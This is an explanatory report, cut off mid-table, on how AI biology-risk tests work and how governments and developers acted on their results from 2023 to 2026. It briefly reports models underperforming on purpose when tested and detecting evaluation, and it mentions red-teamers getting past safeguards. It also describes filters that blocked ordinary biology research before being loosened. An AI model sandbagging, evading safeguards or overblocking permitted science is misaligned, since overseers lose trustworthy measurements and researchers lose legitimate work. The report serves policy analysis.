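# Biosecurity governance of AI tools for the life sciences: how governments have responded to test results

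## How AI biology tests work and who acts on the results

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms and toxins. AI became a practical concern for biosecurity around 2023, when developers, governments and independent researchers began testing whether AI models help people do biology that could cause serious harm. Companies now use these tests when deciding how to release a model, and some governments have begun to write testing into law. How well government responses fit the results depends on what each kind of test can show.

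Most of the difficulty comes from dual use, where the same knowledge or tool serves both legitimate science and deliberate harm. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that almost all biological research poses little risk to the public. The worry centres on a few capabilities, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity, which a vaccine designer needs to do and an attacker might want to do. In chemistry, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* how researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. Banning such tools would also take them away from drug developers.

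This report covers two kinds of AI. Language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are general models that read and write text. Specialised biological models learn from data such as protein or genome sequences, and scientists use them to predict or design molecules. Language models help more people do what experts can already do, while biological models may extend what even experts can do but are much harder to use. The reporter for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and could make little of the results. Biological models are becoming easier to use as language models learn to operate them for the user. Most of the tests below were built for language models, and written exams cannot be used to test a model that takes gene sequences as input.

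### The tests, from cheapest to most realistic

The most important quantity is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Novice uplift is uplift in people with little biology training, and expert uplift is uplift in trained biologists. Only tests with human participants measure uplift directly. Cheaper tests measure the model alone, so someone has to infer what a person would do with it.

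A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score a model, usually without a human user. Benchmarks cost little to repeat and allow comparison between companies and over time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a mid-2025 review of company practice by the research group Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The meaning of a score depends heavily on the questions. Some sets resemble a science quiz, while the Virology Capabilities Test consists of laboratory troubleshooting problems, often with images, whose answers should not turn up in a web search. In another common set, models look for errors that the designers planted in published protocols, though a real attacker could look up the correct version.

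Epoch AI concludes that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because no question set reproduces the complications of real work. A low score is reassuring, however, only if the evaluators got the model to show everything it could do. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed when tested, and say that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

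In expert red-teaming, specialists try to extract harmful help from a model, changing tactics as they go. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that published a taxonomy of biology tests in December 2024, stresses the use of red-teaming to probe safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a model, such as refusals, filters, account monitoring and vetted access. Red-teamers can find failures that no one thought to write a question about. But red-teaming on its own has no control group, so it cannot show how far the same specialists would have got with a search engine instead. The findings also depend on who is on the team and how many attempts they make, and a team that finds nothing may just have run out of time.

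It also matters whether safeguards were on during the test. Many capability tests are run before the developer adds safeguards, to learn what the model can do without them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that a company that publishes only scores taken with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once users get around them.

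In an agentic evaluation, the model itself carries out a multi-step task using software or laboratory automation. Most of this work happens in silico (entirely on a computer) rather than in a wet lab, where people or machines handle physical samples. The test gives some idea of how much skill a user could do without, but it does not show whether an untrained person would set the agent the right task or notice that it had failed. Success on a computer also does not prove that a design works. As Pannu and colleagues note, someone still has to make and test the molecule, and doing that with a dangerous design creates its own risk of an accident.

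A human uplift study compares people who have a model with a control group that does not. In the cheaper version, participants answer questions or write plans on paper, and graders score them. This version cannot show whether someone who wrote a good plan could carry it out. Researchers usually assign the model at random, so a difference between the groups has few other explanations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some that remain, including control participants who secretly use a chatbot and developers who update the model partway through the study. In a sustained interactive evaluation, participants work with models for hours, days or weeks, which is long enough to ask follow-up questions, be misled and perhaps recover.

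The missing factor is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly themselves. Researchers disagree about how high a barrier this is. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argues that safety assessments give it too much weight, and cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case only partly supports the argument, since an explosive, unlike a pathogen, does not have to be kept alive. Still, Epoch AI found that expert virologists do not rank hands-on skill clearly above other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory.

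A human uplift study in a wet lab is the only test that measures hands-on skill. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a typical design, in which novices attempt a defined laboratory procedure of several steps, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet. Laws and treaties prohibit making biological weapons, so researchers substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A study may overstate uplift if it supplies lab space and equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. It may also understate uplift if it lasts only a few weeks and the volunteers have little stake in success. These studies are also slow, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

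None of the tests measures whether anyone intends to carry out an attack. According to Transformer, biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year.

### Finding no effect and ruling one out

Uplift studies often report a risk ratio with a confidence interval. The risk ratio is the success rate of the group using a model divided by the success rate of the group without one. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event counted is usually an illness.) Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, 50 with a model and 50 with only the internet. If 15 succeed in the model group and 10 in the internet group, the risk ratio is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

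Another hundred novices would have produced a somewhat different number. The 95% confidence interval is a range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers ran the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. Here the interval runs from about 0.75 to 3.0. Because it includes 1, which means no effect, the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. But the trial is compatible with a model that reduces novices' success by about a quarter and also with one that triples it.

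With 1,000 people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 1.2 to 1.9. That trial would establish an effect and make a doubling unlikely. A trial can rule out a worrying effect only if the upper end of its interval falls below the smallest effect that would cause concern, and someone has to set that threshold beforehand.

Small trials rarely reach statistical significance, even when the effect is real. If a model raised success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss the effect about four times in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, much stricter than the usual 0.05. At that threshold, the same trial would miss the effect about nineteen times in twenty. The stricter threshold is a sensible protection against false discoveries,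 but in a safety test, missing a real effect may be the more harmful mistake. Many real studies have been far smaller than this hypothetical one. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes wet-lab trials with sample sizes of eight and ten.

A study too small for statistics can still be informative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot from Los Alamos, argues for observing how a model's help does or does not turn into laboratory skill, and for worrying less about statistical significance. Later work by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, supports this idea. They reviewed the records of a 2025 trial that had found no significant difference overall. The models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no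 longer make, so the null result was partly due to the models of 2025.

### From a score to a decision

A test score leads to action only after someone has decided what it means. Pannu and colleagues argue for deciding this in advance, by giving each capability of concern its own test, with a threshold for each test and a planned response if the threshold is reached.

The process starts with a threat scenario, a description of who might do what harm and where a model could help. Developers and government security specialists write these scenarios, and much of the relevant information is classified. Developers then run most of the tests, while government institutes and outside groups such as SecureBio and RAND run others. The American institute is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. It began as the US AI Safety Institute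 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The British institute is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment testing.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger measures will apply. Developers have written most of the detailed ones, in safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Thresholds can also be hard to interpret. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the score of the internet-only group, which was 25%. As Epoch AI pointed out, this put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether the scale went above 100%. Risk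 ratios have a similar limit, because if a quarter of the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 4. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues would have companies state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability.

If a model crosses the threshold, or the developer cannot show that it has not, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether and how to release it. A legislature can make any of these steps a legal duty, and a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can write the measurement methods that the duty relies on. Governments can also take measures that do not involve the model, such as requiring synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check what customers order and who they are, or paying for defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a British programme to fund defences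 with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments.

Sometimes a test produces a worrying result and no rule changes. One cause is delay. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that testing lags behind the models, so a legislature may be looking at results for a system that its developer has already replaced. In other cases, a rule or precaution rests on limited evidence. Several developers tightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, although they had not shown that the models did. Epoch AI thought the published tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but still judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified.

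Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Precaution on thin evidence is defensible when the harm could be very large and the measure is easy to reverse, but it still has drawbacks, some of which fall on legitimate researchers. A single test result can also lead to both too little action and too much. For example, it might lead to no law but prompt a company to install a filter that blocks a working virologist.

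## 2023 and 2024: the first human tests and the first government commitments

The first widely cited test of whether chatbots could help novices cause a pandemic was a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four non-scientists questioned GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots. The chatbots refused few requests. Within the hour they had named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested how someone without the skills might get materials and outside help.

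Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. But they did not think any of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and they accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

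The exercise had no control group working with the internet alone, and participants could use search engines on their own devices, so the chatbots' contribution is unknown. According to the paper, the published protocols were so detailed that readers hardly needed a chatbot to explain them, which suggests that much of the information was already available through a search engine. Nobody tried any laboratory work. The methods section describes the work as a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. The exercise does show that the safeguards of mid-2023 did little to stop a chatbot from discussing such things.

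Soice and colleagues nonetheless found the result worrying enough to call for outside specialists to test any language model larger than GPT-3 before public release. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and all DNA makers to screen orders. They estimated that those papers made up less than 1% of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

### From voluntary commitments to an executive order

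Governments responded within weeks. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their AI systems internally and externally before release, including for biosecurity risks, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. The commitments included no capability threshold and no penalty for breaking them.

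RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (17 October 2023) described a preliminary study in which experts played attackers. It warned that attacks that had failed for lack of knowledge might succeed if AI supplied that knowledge. RAND did not publish its comparison with teams using only the internet until January 2024.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, before that comparison was published. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the final report of the RAND study, summarizes the order's main requirements. Companies with the most advanced models had to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and report the findings to the federal government, though not to the public. The threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations used in training.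 According to outside estimates, no model released by then had reached it. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order also included novice uplift in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general model that posed a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to pose one. The first example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make or use biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Nobody had yet published a controlled measurement of whether any model did this.

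Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that listed biotechnology among the areas of particular concern. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

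The American institute started with few resources. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, described decaying buildings at NIST, an expected budget cut and government pay scales that could not match company salaries. Staff were also reportedly angry over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and some feared that his views on catastrophic risk would compromise the agency's objectivity.

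### The first controlled studies

In the RAND study, 12 teams of three researchers took part in a planning exercise. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed language models. Assignment was random.

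Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the two scores (their geometric mean). This penalises plans with uneven scores. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, whereas 3 and 3 give 3.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and internet-only teams averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points below, but neither difference was significant. No plan scored 7 or higher, the range labeled satisfactory.

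The study by Mouton and colleagues is evidence against a large average effect of language models on planning a biological attack, at least for the two models tested with their safeguards on. That is a more modest claim than their conclusion that such planning was beyond the language models of summer 2023. They estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 points would have required ten times as many teams. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan at about 4.3, in the band labelled problematic.

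The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. Two extra teams that had a model but little background in biology or AI produced two of the three weakest plans. After the others had struggled to get useful answers, RAND also added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Judging by the chat logs, this team seems to have done well because it read the scientific literature carefully rather than because of the model. Its score is hard to compare with the rest because only four experts graded the plan, and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered other scores by more than half a point on average.

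OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published on 31 January, describes a study of 100 people working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage OpenAI identified in making and releasing a biological threat. Graders did not know who had used the model.

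On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction, and using the model did not save time. OpenAI described the effect as a mild uplift at most.

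The statistical correction became the main point of dispute. A study that makes many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there could be 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.001. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. Walsh reports that critics seized on this.

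Both sides had a point. Researchers who see the results and then single out the one measure that came out well often mislead themselves. But OpenAI had designed the study as an early warning that more caution is due, and a strict statistical correction suits that purpose badly. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as the main measure in advance. It acknowledged that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

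The study also cannot show whether the experts gained more because they knew what to ask or because they had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions. The students used the standard model, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get past its safeguards.

The scoring may also have hidden some effects. A participant who missed an early step lost credit for the later steps in that part of the task, however good those later steps were. This reflects how a real process would fail, but Walsh points out that it gives similar scores to someone who made one early mistake and someone who knew nothing.

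### Agreements, joint tests and draft guidance

By the summer of 2024, the common view, consistent with the null results, was that existing language models did not raise the risk of a biological weapon. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported that August that experts at OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere held this view, though many researchers expected later models to raise the risk. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and co-authors wanted governments to test high-risk biological models before release, and called developers' own commitments "important" but not enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought researchers should first establish what biological models could do in a laboratory.

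On 29 August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The US and UK institutes then carried out their first joint pre-deployment tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December, after each model's release.

The biology parts of this work tested the models alone, not people using them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) notes that in joint pilot studies by the institutes, models did better on tasks with DNA and protein sequences when they could run code and use standard biology software. Testers who leave out such tools may therefore underestimate the model a customer will use. The finding does not directly show how much models help novices.

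*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) was the institute's draft guidance for developers. Executive Order 14110 had required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing. The first draft came out in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. On 15 January 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft with a new appendix on chemistry and biology.

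The voluntary guidance had seven objectives, covering a model from planning to use. Before training, a developer would list who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm and which of those tasks the model could help with. It would estimate the added risk over tools that people already have, plan its safeguards, and protect the model from theft. It would then test the model before release and decide whether the safeguards were good enough. After release, it would watch for misuse and publish what it could about the whole process.

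NIST suggested starting with cheap tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and paying for more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. It said testers should try to get the best performance out of the model and allow for attackers with more time or money than the testers have. A developer with little money could compare its model with a better-studied one. For example, if the better-studied model had given novices real help in a laboratory trial, and the new model scored far lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the developer might judge the new model's risk manageable.

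NIST's biology appendix recommends that human uplift studies use samples large enough to rule out an effect of worrying size. It also recommends that laboratory studies last long enough for participants to make several attempts, because people improve a lot after their first failures. NIST advises looking closely at the best performers too, since a few very successful participants may represent a serious risk even when the average gain is small. The January 2024 studies probably would not have met the advice on sample size. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

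President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft appeared. Comments on the draft closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists the end of the consultation as the latest entry in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST has since invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft, AI 800-2, about automated benchmarks for language models.

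### The sceptical reading

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues asked whether the evidence justified this activity. They tabulated four studies of language models. RAND and OpenAI had compared using a model with using the internet alone and found no significant uplift, while Soice and colleagues had made no such comparison. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but had not fully described its methods or statistics. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies, so they were less independent than they appeared.

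Their second argument was that information is an early link in what they call the biorisk chain. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and then has to make the agent, test it and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at any later stage, so better answers from a chatbot might change the likelihood of an attack very little. The historical record fits this view, since Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero.

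Peppin and colleagues concluded from this that current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They cited the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had said much the same in January 2024. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps leading to harm, and policymakers to focus on models built or adapted for biology rather than on all general models.

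Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence was too weak to support strong claims of danger, but it was also too weak to support a strong claim of safety. They themselves describe the literature as immature and limited in its methods, and their data were not good enough to support their conclusion about current models.

The two controlled studies were also limited because they tested models from mid-2023 and mostly left the models' refusals in place. In the RAND study, one model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. In its own study, OpenAI disabled web browsing and data analysis for security reasons. Only the experts in that study had a model that did not refuse, and they showed the largest gains. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards and said their results "could not disprove" the existence of risk. By the time Peppin and colleagues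 published, developers had released several stronger models.

This reply explains how a study could miss a real effect, but it does not show that there was one. Evidence of uplift would have to come from new experiments, preferably with people doing physical work, and some had begun. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described tests under way at Los Alamos National Laboratory since July 2024, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive.

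### Whether policy ran ahead of the data

The White House commitments, the executive order and both institutes all came before the first published comparison of people using a model with people working without one. When such comparisons were published and showed no significant effect, neither government withdrew its measures in response.

Most of those measures, however, were ways of getting data. Governments asked companies to test and report, and set up public bodies that could do some testing themselves. None of the measures kept a language model off the market. Outside researchers would have struggled to produce the evidence first because, as Walsh notes, funding a university or a non-profit does not give it access to unreleased or modified models. OpenAI could give its experts a version of GPT-4 without refusals because it owned the model. Asking for tests before there was proof of harm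 was reasonable, and RAND and OpenAI both wanted more testing after their null results.

The measures were weaker on test quality. Peppin and colleagues warned against requiring assessments that lack a sound theory of harm or a rigorous method, and the order came close to doing that. It called for results nine months before NIST offered even a draft description of a good test. Companies could meet their early commitments with very different tests, so differences between their reports might have reflected the testing methods more than the models.

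## 2025: models outscore virologists and developers tighten safeguards

In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) gave evaluators a common measure of how well AI models can work out why a virology experiment has failed, an ability that the written studies of 2024 had barely tested. The benchmark comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biology risks. The best models outscored most expert virologists on it from the start. Before the end of the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger safeguards on their leading models, although none of the companies had shown that a model could bring a novice close to a weapon.

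### What the virology test measures

The VCT has 322 questions, which SecureBio says cover practical matters such as isolating viruses, altering their genes and growing tissue cultures. They focus on methods with dual-use potential and leave out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material, so the test measures knowledge close to dangerous work.

The scoring is strict. A model or an expert must pick out all the correct answers to a question, and a nearly right selection gets no credit. If a question has five true-or-false statements, someone who judges each one correctly three times in four will get the whole question right only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). The experts' average of 22.1% therefore does not show that they know little virology. On the same assumption, a score of 57% corresponds to judging about nine statements in ten correctly. The gap between expert and machine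 is real, but it would be narrower if measured statement by statement.

Each expert answered only some of the test's questions, all from their own specialties. This gave the experts an advantage, but OpenAI's o3, the leading model when the test came out, still outscored 94% of them on the same questions. Scores have risen since. Anthropic reported 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. That month, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested before, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that.

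These figures can't be used to rank the models because the testing methods differed. Anthropic gave its models search tools and reported the best score from several versions, including one without safeguards, while SecureBio averaged at least ten runs of a single version.

Answering a troubleshooting question is also different from helping someone solve a problem in the lab. The question is written by a person who knows which details matter, but a novice may not notice the detail that explains the failure, and so may never type it in. In February 2026 researchers reported how novices scored on the VCT with a model's help, which is more useful for safety decisions.

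Models also outscore experts in other areas of biology. Dev and colleagues at RAND surveyed biology benchmarks in November 2025 and found leading models ahead of experts on a range of them. SecureBio has since built tests of molecular biology, of work on especially worrying human pathogens, and of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 outscored all the experts on the first two tests. On the third, it outscored all but one, who had answered only two questions.

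Refusals complicate such comparisons. On the pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. The questions it answered may have been easier, so the scores don't show which model has more knowledge of pathogens.

### When a test stops separating models

Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models from each other, the definition used in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 widely used text benchmarks. A benchmark can saturate at scores well below 100%, for instance if the remaining questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

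*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examined the problem question by question using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In a common version of the theory, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−b)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A model one unit more able would get that question right 73% of the time, so evaluators could quickly tell the two models apart. If the question's difficulty is four units below the weaker model's ability, the chances are 98.2% and 99.3%, and evaluators would need thousands of attempts to see a difference.

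Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are now too easy for AI models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which are also the ones that theory links to real-world risk. When most questions in a test are easy, the average score will rise by only a point or two even if performance on the few hard ones improves a great deal.

The best published scores on the VCT are below 60%, so the test is not saturated, but it has become much less useful as a warning sign. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Models passed that threshold in 2025 and have stayed above it, and Anthropic's recent models score more than twice as high. Anthropic has dropped some other biology tests because Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated them.

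Developers and testers have responded by writing harder tests. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, for example, tests scientific judgement from imperfect evidence, because current models already score near the maximum on much of BixBench, an earlier test of data analysis. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say the purpose of testing has also changed, from measuring whether a model knows biology to measuring whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

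### How scores became safeguards

Anthropic was the first developer to tighten its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). All its models up to Claude Sonnet 3.7 had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3.

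According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. But its policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below one. The policy allowed the company to err on the side of caution, and Anthropic said it might remove the measures if later tests cleared the model. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

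ASL-3 combined safeguards against misuse by customers with protections against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. To prevent misuse, separate AI classifiers screened the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find weaknesses and searched past traffic for signs of successful attacks. These safeguards were meant to prevent extended help through a whole chain of weapons work, rather than access to single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, since a thief who had them could run the model without any classifier. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights.

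In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology, the company's label for a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and had applied the rating as a precaution. In August Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons-related help under the company's own framework. That level is set below the capability threshold to leave time for a response.

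Several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues made this one of the main findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they considered the effect on real-world risk substantially uncertain, because producing a weapon involves practical barriers that a model may not remove.

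### Does "we cannot rule it out" justify the safeguards?

The companies' reasoning can be laid out in five steps:

1. If a model did help novices make a biological weapon, the harm could be enormous.
2. A low score on a knowledge test would be good evidence that the model cannot help much, but the best models now outscore experts.
3. Only studies of people using the model could still clear it, and those studies have been too small or too artificial to exclude a worrying effect.
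4. So the developer cannot show that the model is below the threshold.
5. A developer that cannot show this should act as if the model were above it.

The first four steps hold up fairly well, as long as nobody reads the second as a demonstration that novices can now do virology.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, a rule about the burden of proof. Let *p* be the chance that the model gives attackers real help, *L* the expected harm if it does, *r* the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards to everyone else. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is larger than *C*. "We cannot rule it out" means only that *p* is not zero. That may suffice if *L* is large enough, but then the same argument would have justified the stricter measures for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without them, and for many older models. So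 the tests need to show that *p* is higher for one model than for another. In 2025 they probably did, but they did not estimate *p* itself, and nobody has a good estimate.

A rule like Anthropic's also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a developer whose tests are too vague to clear a model has to keep paying for safeguards. But a developer that hasn't agreed to such a rule can run the same vague tests, find nothing conclusive and release the model as it is.

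Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had broader biology filters than Opus 4, and they blocked a lot of ordinary science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% that August, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model.

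On balance, the precaution of 2025 looks right, mainly because it was narrow and the companies could undo it. An 85% cut within two months suggests that *C* was much higher than necessary in the first version of the 2026 filters. It also shows that a company can correct such a mistake quickly, which would be harder with a statute.

### Anthropic's own trials

Anthropic has published more human uplift trials than its competitors. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed one such trial for Anthropic in July 2025 and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. (The institute evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4.)

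In the Claude Opus 4 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score, while Anthropic's threshold was five times. The *System card* for Opus 4 covers ten sets of tests on biology and related weapons, after which Anthropic still could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

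Later trials used a harder task and better-qualified participants, who were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult-to-make virus whose production method is already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic said in advance that it would regard an average below 1.8 failures as notable.

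| Model | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | 63%, against 25% with internet only |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virus protocol | 10, plus 11 controls | 5.6 critical failures on average |
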